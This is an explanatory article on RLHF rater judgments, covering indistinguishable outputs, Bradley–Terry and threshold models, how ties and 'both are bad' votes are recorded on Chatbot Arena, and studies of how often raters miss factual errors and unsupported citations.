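# Outputs that human raters cannot tell apart, and what reward models learn from them

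## What does it mean that raters cannot tell two outputs apart?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it because many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone, are hard to write down as a rule, while most people can say which of two answers is better. Its modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A person who judges outputs is called a rater, whether they are a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user. RLHF can teach a model only what raters' judgments convey, so it matters what raters fail to notice.

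### From judgments to a trained model

RLHF has three steps and usually starts from a model that developers have already trained to imitate human-written answers. In the first step, a rater sees a prompt with two outputs and picks one, and the record of that choice is a preference pair. Some interfaces also accept a tie, a judgment that neither output is better. Others use a forced choice, in which the rater has to pick. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without a midpoint. Developers reduced the eight-point ratings to a plain A-or-B label before training. The winning output only has to look better than the other one, and both may be poor or wrong.

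Next, developers fit a reward model, which gives any output a single number, its score. In practice this is often a language model whose last layer they have swapped for one that produces a number. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and their difference is the margin. If A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5, the margin is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, roughly 73 raters in 100 should choose A. A margin of 3 gives 95%, and a margin of zero gives 50%. Adding 10 to both scores changes none of these figures, so pairwise choices can only determine differences between scores, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out. Training adjusts the scores to make the probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely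 as possible.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by modeling a rater who perceives each output's score plus some random error and picks the output with the higher total. The formula follows if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. Researchers first used models of this family to describe how people tell perceptual stimuli apart, and the models represent imperfect perception only as random error around a score. A property that raters never perceive is missing from the scores that best explain their choices, and it does not make those choices noisier.

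Last, developers train the policy, the language model itself, to write outputs that score highly. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty:

average r(output) − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and τ sets the size of the penalty for moving. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. Many developers also use AI models as judges in place of people, though the exact mix behind the latest systems is unknown, according to Lambert.

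### One wrong date

Suppose two short biographies of Marie Curie are identical except for the year of her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biography A gives the correct year, 1911, and Biography B gives 1912. Two hundred raters each have to pick one, and 100 pick A and 100 pick B.

The raters may have missed the error. In that case the two biographies are an indistinguishable pair, meaning that they differ in a way the rater does not notice under the conditions of the task. This includes a rater who overlooks the year, and also one who sees that the years differ but doesn't know which is right, because that rater still hasn't noticed which biography is more accurate. Neither rater has a basis for choosing, so both may as well choose at random.

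Indifferent raters produce the same numbers as raters who cannot tell the outputs apart. An indifferent rater knows that 1912 is wrong but does not care, perhaps because the instructions were to judge the style.

Whether two outputs are equal in quality depends on the outputs, not on who reads them. If the date in B were corrected, and the only remaining difference were that one text had "in 1911" and the other "during 1911", the two would be equally good. Even a rater who missed nothing would have no reason to favour either.

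In all three cases the raters' choices can split evenly, and under the Bradley–Terry formula an even split means a margin of zero. The developer can't tell from the split which case produced it, and only one of the three calls for checking dates more carefully.

A rater can also notice the difference and judge it wrongly. Someone who misremembers the prize as a 1912 award will see both years and pick B on purpose. If 120 of the 200 raters share that mistake and the other 80 know better, B wins by 120 to 80. This is worse than an even split, because the reward model now has positive evidence in favour of the false date, but it does at least leave a trace that someone with the right answer could find. (Equal numbers of right and wrong memories would cancel out, and the split would be even again.)

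Pointing out a difference between two outputs shows whether a rater missed it or is indifferent to it. Told that Curie's prize came in 1911, a rater who missed the error switches to A, while an indifferent rater still has no preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) draws a related distinction between indifference, where a person holds two things to be equal in value, and an incomplete preference, where the person has not ranked them. Some incomplete preferences have exactly one resolution, which the person could reach through observation or reflection. A rater who cares about accuracy but has not looked up the year has this kind of incomplete preference, and would prefer A after looking it up.

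In real data, an even split can also come from disagreement among raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy. If half the raters hold each view, their choices split evenly even though their preferences are strong. Collecting more pairwise comparisons may not reveal these opposing preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that, when raters' preferences differ, no finite set of pairwise choices identifies the mix, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more outputs. Raters' choices may also not express preferences at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "non-attitudes" from behavioural science for responses that people give without holding any opinion. In the two RLHF datasets they examined, the inconsistency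 in responses was systematic and leaned in particular directions.

That last finding weakens the coin-toss comparison, because people with no basis for a choice do not always choose at random. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. We can therefore expect an even split between equal outputs only if the developer has shuffled which one appears on which side. Shuffling corrects only for position. The Curie biographies match in everything but the year, but in ordinary data two outputs also differ in length, layout and tone. A rater who misses the error will choose by those other differences, so the vote can be lopsided even when nobody noticed the error.

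A developer also can't reliably sort the cases by asking raters for their reasons. In Wu's own experiment, 50 people compared AI answers, and four times each they then saw the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant praised a substituted answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. The page where participants justified their choice showed only one answer, and they couldn't look back at the other, so the experiment tested how well people remember and explain their choices, not whether they can tell answers apart side by side. The result is still a good reason to distrust explanations that raters give afterwards.

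### Cells and partitions

Suppose the Curie biography contains ten dates, each of which can be right or wrong. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions. For a rater who checks no dates and remembers none, all the versions form a single cell, which is a group of outputs the rater cannot tell apart. A rater who checks three of the dates has eight cells of 128 versions each, and within a cell, each of the other seven dates can be right or wrong. A rater who checks all ten has 1,024 cells of one version each. Together, a rater's cells make up the rater's partition.

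A rater's choice between two outputs can depend only on which cells they belong to, so replacing an output with another from the same cell doesn't change the probability of each choice. For example, if a rater checks only three of the ten dates in a biography, a version with the other seven wrong will do as well as a flawless one.

A partition depends on the rater and the working conditions, and the same person will have a different one on a different day. Time is the most obvious condition. Christiano and colleagues report that their contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds, which may be enough for a clip of one or two seconds but is too short to look up a year. Tools also change the partition, since a rater with a search engine can tell the 1911 and 1912 biographies apart. A historian of chemistry may be able to do so without one, but that expertise won't help with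 a bug in a computer program. Instructions such as "check every date" change both what the rater looks for and what the rater counts as better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds fatigue and interface design to these conditions.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a preference label as "a situated record of comparative judgment" and not as a measurement of quality. The paper also raises the possibility that shared conditions make raters err together, so that a hundred judgments carry less information than a hundred independent ones would. It presents this as plausible and testable but does not measure it. For example, a hundred raters with the same two-minute limit and no search engine will tend to miss the same wrong dates. When raters systematically miss a kind of difference that matters, they have a blind spot, and hiring more raters to work under the same conditions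 does little to fix it.

### Luce's threshold

Cells rest on an assumption that is easy to overlook. If A looks the same as B, and B looks the same as C, then A has to look the same as C, or the three could not share a cell. Economists long made the matching assumption about indifference. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped it, on the ground that people do not discriminate perfectly between values. In the simplest version of the model, each option has a value u, and a person prefers A to B only if

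u(A) > u(B) + δ

where δ is the just noticeable difference, the gap that the values must exceed before the person registers it. If neither option clears the other by more than δ, the person notices no difference.

Now suppose that a flawless biography is worth 10, that each wrong date takes off 1, and that a rater who goes by the general impression of reliability has a δ of 1.5. Biography A has no wrong dates, B has one and C has two, so their values are 10, 9 and 8. The rater cannot tell A from B or B from C, because each gap is 1, but prefers A to C, because that gap is 2. No set of cells can reproduce this pattern, because B would have to share a cell with both A and C, while A and C would have to be in different cells.

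*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) reproduces Luce's example of 401 cups of coffee. The first cup contains one cube of sugar, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more, so the last contains five. Somebody who likes one cube better than five will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but will prefer the first to the last. Suzuki also states a theorem by Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes that makes the threshold model testable. For a finite set of options, a single constant δ can account for a person's preferences exactly when those preferences meet three conditions. One of them is that whenever the person prefers w to x and x to y, then for any other option z, the person prefers w to z or z to y.

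Cells are therefore an idealisation, but they work well enough for many errors. For example, a rater either looks up the year of Curie's prize or doesn't. The threshold suits qualities that vary by degree, such as padding, vagueness or general sloppiness.

Luce's threshold and the Bradley–Terry formula also treat small differences differently. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, notes that Luce's 1956 model does not specify which option a person takes when the gap in value is below δ. Luce's 1959 model, which for pairs amounts to the Bradley–Terry formula, has no threshold, so even the smallest gap shifts the odds a little. Horan objects instead to how it treats large gaps, because a hopeless option always keeps some chance of winning. Christiano and colleagues worried that this chance would be too small for their raters, so they assumed that 10% of answers were random, which kept the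 worse clip's chance from falling below 5%. When raters are forced to choose, the data include choices between options whose gap is below δ. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, observe that people who must choose between options they cannot tell apart will sometimes state the wrong preference. Other formulas give ties their own probability.

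More data can help only if the difference between two outputs is hard to notice rather than impossible to notice. If 2 raters in 100 know the year of Curie's prize and the other 98 guess, Biography A wins 51% of the choices, a margin of 0.04. Telling 51% apart from 50% with ordinary statistical confidence takes around 10,000 judgments, so a developer with 200 would see nothing unusual. If all the raters guess, even ten million judgments would not reveal the difference.

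Losses too small for raters to notice can add up to one they would notice. Suppose a biography gets worse in steps of 0.1, with δ still at 1.5. A rater who compares each version with the one just before it will never object, but a rater who compares each version with the original will object at the sixteenth step, when the total loss reaches 1.6. A well-known puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the same structure. A person wears a device with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each step up adds a negligible amount of pain and pays $10,000, and the person may never turn the dial back. Every step looks worth taking, yet at the end the person would gladly give up all the money to return to zero. RLHF has some of the same conditions, because developers often train in several rounds and, as Lambert explains, prefer to collect judgments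 on outputs from the current family of models. Raters in a late round may therefore never see what the first model wrote. If developers reset the starting model each round, the penalty for moving away from it limits such drift only within that round. Developers could easily check for drift across rounds by having raters compare new outputs directly with those from the earliest version.

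## What does a recorded tie tell us?

When raters must choose between two outputs, an even split can result from missed errors, indifference or real equality. A tie option lets raters say that neither output is better, but they also use it for different reasons, and some interfaces and datasets don't distinguish between those reasons.

### Draws on public voting sites

Most of the public evidence on ties comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for one of them or declare a draw. Researchers turn the votes into a rating for each model, often with formulas from chess. The Elo formula changes a model's rating after each vote:

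new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The Elo system scores a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by K times the difference between its actual and expected results, and the expected result depends on the gap between the two ratings. If model A has 1,200 points and model B has 1,000, A's expected result is 0.76. With K at 10, a draw moves 2.6 points from A to B. Draws pull unequal ratings together, which makes sense only if a draw is evidence that the models are about equally good.

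Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested that assumption on three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text chat, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that interpret images. Draws made up 30–40% of each set. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. In a second run, they still predicted the draws but did not update the ratings after them. Accuracy rose slightly, by roughly 1–3% in relative terms. With Bradley–Terry ratings on the search votes, for instance, it went from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement came from ignoring draws rather than from making fewer updates.

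They also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, score 3,000 of the text-chat queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were more likely on queries that scored 0 for difficulty (a risk ratio of 1.37) or 0 for subjectivity (1.35). If 35 in 100 other queries ended in a draw, a ratio of 1.37 would mean about 48 in 100 for the easiest ones. The gap between the two competing models' ratings hardly mattered, except that draws were a little rarer in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps (risk ratios of 0.89–0.96).

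If a strong model and a weak one are asked for the capital of France, both will say Paris. The rater records a tie, and the Elo formula moves points from the strong model to the weak one, although the question was too easy to reveal anything about either.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a much stronger link between ties and closely matched models. The analysis covered the 34 pairs of Arena models that had at least 200 votes for one side or the other. The median pair tied in 11.4% of votes, but the median was 21.1% among pairs where neither model had won more than 60% of the decided votes. Across all 34 pairs, the tie rate had a correlation of −0.575 with how lopsided the contest was. With so few pairs, this is a rough estimate, but it still makes it hard to defend reading draws as pure noise. The query matters, and the closeness of the models probably does too.

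### "Tie" and "both are bad"

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counted. Chatbot Arena has had separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad" since April 2023. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". The total, 35.7%, is within the range that Tang and colleagues report for draws. Tang and colleagues describe only one kind of draw, so they very likely merged the two buttons. Lee's tie rate is much lower, which suggests that Lee counted only the "tie" button. If easy queries produce ties and hard ones produce "both are bad" votes, merging the two would make the effect of difficulty harder to detect, and perhaps the effect of closeness as well.

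Raters use the two buttons differently. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. The researchers checked whether harder prompts or changes to the website could explain the rise, and concluded that raters had become harder to please. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the two answers. When raters picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model won as often as before.

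Chen and colleagues model a rater who rejects both answers whenever the better one falls below some standard. If the standard is 5 and the two answers are worth 4 and 1, the rater votes "both are bad" despite seeing a clear difference between them, and the vote doesn't record which answer was better. A "both are bad" vote therefore doesn't show that the rater found the answers equal, let alone indistinguishable.

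Projects record ties differently. In the data that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* catalogues, a tie counts as 0.5, but a rejection of both answers counts as 0, the same as a loss. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes an interface that offers "both good" and "both bad" alongside the two preferences, so a rater who can't tell which answer is more accurate must either judge the quality of both or choose one.

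### From models to single outputs

Tang and colleagues study whether a draw shows that two models are equal. RLHF, however, trains on pairs of outputs. When both models answer "Paris", the draw is accurate about the outputs but misleading as evidence that the models are equal.

Suppose someone asks when Marie Curie won her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and one model says 1911 and the other 1912. This query is also easy and objective. A rater who doesn't look up the year may declare a draw, which will be counted with the draws about Paris. GPT-4.1 rated the queries and not the answers, so we can't tell from the higher risk ratios how many draws hid a real difference in quality. For the same reason, we can't conclude from the case for ignoring draws in model ratings that developers should drop ties when they train a reward model.

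The lack of a clear winner over many votes is also weak evidence that two models are equal. Lee estimates that detecting a difference takes about 2.63/δ² decided votes, where δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. This gives a 90% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. If a model wins 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the formula gives about 731 votes. A test with 200 votes could easily miss the difference, and a report that the models "tied" would then reflect the small size of the test.

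### Do raters recognise their own choices?

Even when a rater picks a winner, they may not have seen a meaningful difference. Wu's choice-swap experiment, in which people missed 91% of the swaps, is some evidence of this, though weaker than the figure suggests.

Wu recruited the participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Each judged 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and had to explain ten of the choices, including the four that Wu swapped. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected to a swap.

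The participant who praised a substituted answer as accurate was judging a conversation about why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The answer this person had picked said that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The substitute described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun, and the participant praised it for that claim.

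Most of the justifications were not like this one. Wu had AI models sort all 200 by where their content came from:

| What the participant wrote | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 18 |
| Gave reasons that fit the substituted answer | 42 |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 69 |
| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 71 |

In 69 cases, participants were looking at the swapped answer but described the one they had chosen, so they had evidently taken in something about their choice. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people may notice a swap and say nothing.

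Wu also swapped the answers only after participants had chosen, and a developer would have recorded the original choice. Participants' failure to notice a swap therefore isn't evidence that they couldn't tell the answers apart side by side. A direct test would be to show people the same pair again with the sides reversed and count how often they chose the same answer.

The experiment's agreement rate is more relevant to RLHF. Participants chose the same answer as the existing HH-RLHF label 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the dataset's raters about 63% of the time. Wu treats this low agreement as a sign that the labels are unstable, and separately tests how deliberately wrong labels affect reward models.

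But at least two situations could produce the 56.1% figure. Perhaps 12 pairs in 100 had a winner that everybody could see, and people guessed on the other 88. Or nobody guessed, but tastes differed, and each person had a 67% chance of choosing the more popular answer in any pair. Most labels carry no information about the answers in the first case, while all of them carry some in the second. A tie option might have helped to separate the two cases, because people who were guessing could have chosen it instead.

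### Answers from people without an opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets, one of which, PRISM, contains AI responses that people scored on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which a rater gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One rater saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

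The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they couldn't think of a real preference that would explain the scores. They classed another 14 as "constructed preferences", which people put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same response, in which an AI declined to take a position on whether Kanye West is a good role model. The response might have seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

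These proportions cover only inconsistent scores, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all judgments. The classification also depends on the researchers' sense of what people could plausibly care about. And the raters gave scores instead of choosing between two outputs, though Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing can be a more direct task. Someone might score a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next, yet prefer it to a rude reply both times.

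Ties matter because a rater forced to choose between two equally polite greetings has to state a preference, even if the honest answer is that neither is better. Survey researchers have known about this problem for decades. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Later work found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers.

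In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the more inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not average out.

I would not read the whole 18.6% as damage done by people without opinions, however.

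The researchers simulated small panels by drawing five raters at a time. Compared with panels from the full pool, panels from only the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, but panels from only the less consistent half also did so on 11. Any change in who sits on a small panel will flip some close verdicts.

The measure of inconsistency also has a weakness. It compares how widely a rater's scores vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how widely they vary across randomly chosen prompts, but prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who sees that one privacy question is innocent and another is dangerous will score them very differently and may count as inconsistent, while a rater who gives every privacy question a 90 will count as consistent. Filtering out inconsistent raters could therefore remove some of the most observant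 ones.

Reworded prompts give cleaner evidence. In 281 comparisons, the same person rated two prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, and in 16.7% of them the scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. The researchers leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce better reward models.

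### What an interface should record

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving raters an option such as "unsure" or "cannot judge", tracking how often they use it, and not penalising them for it. The evidence on "both are bad" votes suggests also asking raters separately which output is better and whether each one is acceptable. A rater could then reject both biographies of Curie and still record that one was more accurate.

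For the first question, a single tie button is not enough. The possible answers call for different responses from the developer:

| What the rater reports | In the Curie example | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | "I checked the facts, and neither text is better." | Treat the pair as equal on the points checked |
| Both bad | "Neither text is good enough to use." | Get better outputs, and keep the comparison between these two |
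| Cannot tell | "The years differ, and I don't know which is right." | Provide a source or ask someone who knows |
| Did not check | "I didn't look up any dates." | Leave the vote out of any judgment about accuracy |

The meaning of a tie depends as much on the wording of the question as on the buttons. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: applying the developer's own standards to new cases, providing evidence about some fact, and deciding as representatives of the public how a system should behave. "Cannot tell" means something different in each role. If a rater cannot tell which biography is more accurate, the developer should find a better-informed rater. If representatives of the public have no preference between two tones, that may be their answer. Coyne recommends splitting judgments into separate dimensions. This would also help with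 indifference, because a rater could report that the 1911 biography is more accurate but no better written than the other.

Adding a "Cannot tell" button lets raters get through a boring task quickly, and even with more buttons, few people who are paid to check facts will volunteer that they didn't. Developers can compare the answers with a record of how long the rater spent and whether they opened a source. They can also repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

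Whether a tie is a good answer also depends on whether there was a difference to find. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes AI judges' ties as well calibrated when people don't commit to a preference either, but as a loss of resolution when people agree on one. The same applies to human raters. Someone who reads both biographies carefully but misses the wrong year will honestly report that they are equal, and will probably do so again when shown the same pair. To catch that, the developer needs pairs in which the error is already known.

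## Which factual errors and faulty citations do raters miss?

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that, in votes on the part of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web, citations that didn't support a claim helped an answer win about as much as citations that did. This suggests that many people don't open the source and compare it with the claim, which could help them catch factual errors.

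### Citations on Search Arena

Search Arena collected about 12,000 votes in the spring of 2025. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers from roughly 800 conversations into claims and read the web page cited for each one. Gemini labelled each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.

The researchers then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry model. In simplified form:

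log-odds that A wins = a − b + 0.29 × S + 0.27 × I + c × C

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's, and a and b are the general strengths of the two models. S, I and C are A's leads over B in supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations, after rescaling. If the models are equally strong, a one-unit lead in either supporting or irrelevant citations should give A 57% of the votes. The coefficient for contradicting citations, c, was not significantly different from zero.

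Users who opened the sources should have given no credit for irrelevant citations, and might have marked the answer down for them. The near-equal coefficients therefore suggest that users noticed how many citations an answer had but not whether they supported its claims. For such users, an answer with sound citations and the same answer with useless ones belong to the same cell.

The two coefficients could also be similar for other reasons. Longer answers make more claims and tend to have more citations of both kinds, and Search Arena users liked long answers. Unless the regression also holds length constant, both coefficients will partly reflect that preference. Gemini's mistakes would have a similar effect, because any good citations it labels irrelevant would make irrelevant ones look more popular. Many of these cases may have been hard to label. When the researchers inspected them, they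 found pages on loosely related subjects and claims that went slightly beyond the source. A user might even have opened such a page, noticed that it didn't support the claim, and not minded because the page was useful.

The result for contradicting citations is weaker evidence, because if few answers contained them, 800 conversations may be too few to detect even a strong dislike of them.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Even random citations raised people's trust in the answers, which makes it more likely that citations themselves sway people. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because they found the bad ones, although distrustful people may also be more likely to check. The experiment measured trust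 in one answer at a time, so it doesn't show how much a random citation would help an answer when people choose between two.

### Researchers on SciArena

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran *SciArena*, a similar site for questions about scientific literature, where raters did penalise bad citations. The first raters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, while citations that were irrelevant to the claim or contradicted it had one of −0.154. The number of citations mattered little, with a coefficient of 0.039, compared with 0.209 on Search Arena.

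Expertise is the obvious explanation. People who ask a question on Search Arena often don't know the answer, whereas a researcher may recognise a cited paper from its authors and year and know what it found without opening it. The tasks also differ, since only 19.3% of Search Arena prompts asked for a plain fact, and someone who wants a recommendation may not care whether every sentence has a source.

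Incentives may matter too. Search Arena's voters had little reason to spend ten minutes reading sources before voting, while the SciArena team trained its raters and re-tested some of their judgments. When those raters saw the same comparisons again at least two weeks later, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time. They were evidently not guessing, though they could still have missed the same error twice. To separate these explanations, both groups would need to judge the same answers.

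The two sites also measured different things. Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations into one class. If their raters disliked contradictions but never noticed irrelevance, the coefficient for the class could still be negative. The raters may also have recognized a false claim from their own knowledge without looking at its citation.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about coefficients like these. It reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and controlled for more features of the answers, including the diversity of their citations. Its diversity measure is zero for ten citations of one paper and 3.3 for ten citations of ten different papers. When an answer's lead in diversity increased by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in its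 lead in the number of citations lowered its chance by 3.5 points, although Zhao and colleagues had found that more citations had a small positive effect.

So the sign of a coefficient can depend on which other variables are in the regression, and the coefficient of 0.27 for irrelevant citations on Search Arena might also shrink or disappear with more controls. Hou and colleagues did not test whether the citations supported the claims, so their results neither confirm nor refute the penalty that Zhao and colleagues found. They suggest using such regressions to check preference data for unwanted influences.

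### Planted errors

Votes on ordinary answers can't show what share of errors raters catch, because nobody knows how many errors the answers contain. To measure that share, researchers have to plant errors or verify them separately.

In an early experiment of this kind, Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write correct and deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions. The long versions had about 100 words and the short ones about 50. On Amazon's crowd-work site, 377 people compared the answers in pairs, and 20 people whom the paper calls experts judged a sample of the same pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into an Elo rating for each kind of answer:

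| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor error, short | 1002 | 964 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones, and the experts did the reverse. The crowd may have cared more about detail than about accuracy, and other surface features, such as an assertive tone, can also outweigh or hide errors. Wu and Aji therefore also asked people to judge accuracy separately. The crowd rated the accuracy of short correct answers at 963 and that of short answers with several major errors at 955. With an 8-point gap, the correct answer should win about 51% of the time. The experts' ratings were 1040 and 787, so the correct answer should win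 about 81% of the time.

Many of the crowd workers were probably not reading closely, even though the site made them wait 20 seconds before answering. They were asked about accuracy, so indifference to it can hardly explain their result. Neither can a lack of specialist knowledge, since one of the answers with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The experts may have done better mainly because they took more care. They qualified by holding a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and didn't need to know the subject. They judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are rough.

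In the same year, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, compared crowd workers with GPT-4 on 100 answers from Falcon, an open model. The workers and GPT-4 agreed 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any factual error. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements and found that GPT-4 was right in 77% of them. Even if the workers were right every time they agreed with GPT-4, and in 23% of the other 39 cases, they would have judged only about 70 of the 100 answers correctly.

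Unlike crowd workers with limited time, the raters in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) should have been close to ideal. They were PhD-level specialists who posed questions in their own fields. AI systems wrote long research reports on these questions, and the specialists checked individual claims in the reports. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests, some of which contained an error the researchers had planted, such as an invented reference, a reversed cause and effect, or a conclusion that left out an important qualification. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay.

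The specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims contained planted errors and only 23 were sound, though the specialists had no way of knowing the mix. Their 87 correct judgments could include anywhere from none to all 23 of the sound claims, so they caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 errors, or 53% to 73%.

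The specialists then saw an AI fact-checker's verdict on each disputed claim, with its reasons, and could change their own:

| First verdicts | Number of claims | What the specialist did next |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist wrong, AI right | 40 | Corrected the verdict on 32 |
| Both wrong | 16 | Corrected none |
| Specialist right, AI wrong | 23 | Switched to the wrong verdict on 4 |
| Both right | 64 | Changed none |

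When the AI correctly pointed out a mistake, the specialists usually changed their verdict, so they had mostly missed the errors rather than dismissed them as unimportant. When the AI was also wrong, they corrected none of their wrong verdicts, so having time for a second look doesn't explain the improvement. After two more rounds with stronger AI fact-checkers, their accuracy reached 90.9%.

A developer collecting preference pairs should probably expect raters to detect a smaller share of errors than the unaided specialists did. Huang and colleagues directed the specialists to one claim at a time and asked only whether it was true. A rater comparing two whole reports has to decide which claims to check, then weigh any error against everything else in the reports. The AI systems also made many errors of their own: 27% of the claims without planted errors lacked support.

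### Plausible errors and errors outside the text

People find glaring errors more easily than subtle ones. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of AI answers from 1 to 5. Some answers were correct, and others contained a minor or major error that the researchers had verified. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three Google results for each question, and a third ran the search themselves.

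| What people saw | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| The answer and Google results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| The answer and their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

These averages don't show how often raters missed errors, because a rater who notices one small mistake in a mostly correct answer may still reasonably give it a 4. The difference between the groups is better evidence, since people with search results rated the wrong answers lower, which suggests that the group without them had missed errors it would have marked down. But people who saw the Google results, which contained a correct answer for about nine questions in ten, still rated answers with minor errors above the middle of the scale.

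People who said they enjoy thinking hard gave lower ratings to answers with major errors, but not to those with minor ones. Careful thought can expose a claim that makes no sense, but it won't reveal that a believable number is wrong. Users surveyed in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) described catching claims that made no sense. Of those who had come across false AI output, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign, and one wrote that the answers "contradicted common sense". Such surveys overstate how well people catch errors, because people can't report errors they didn't notice.

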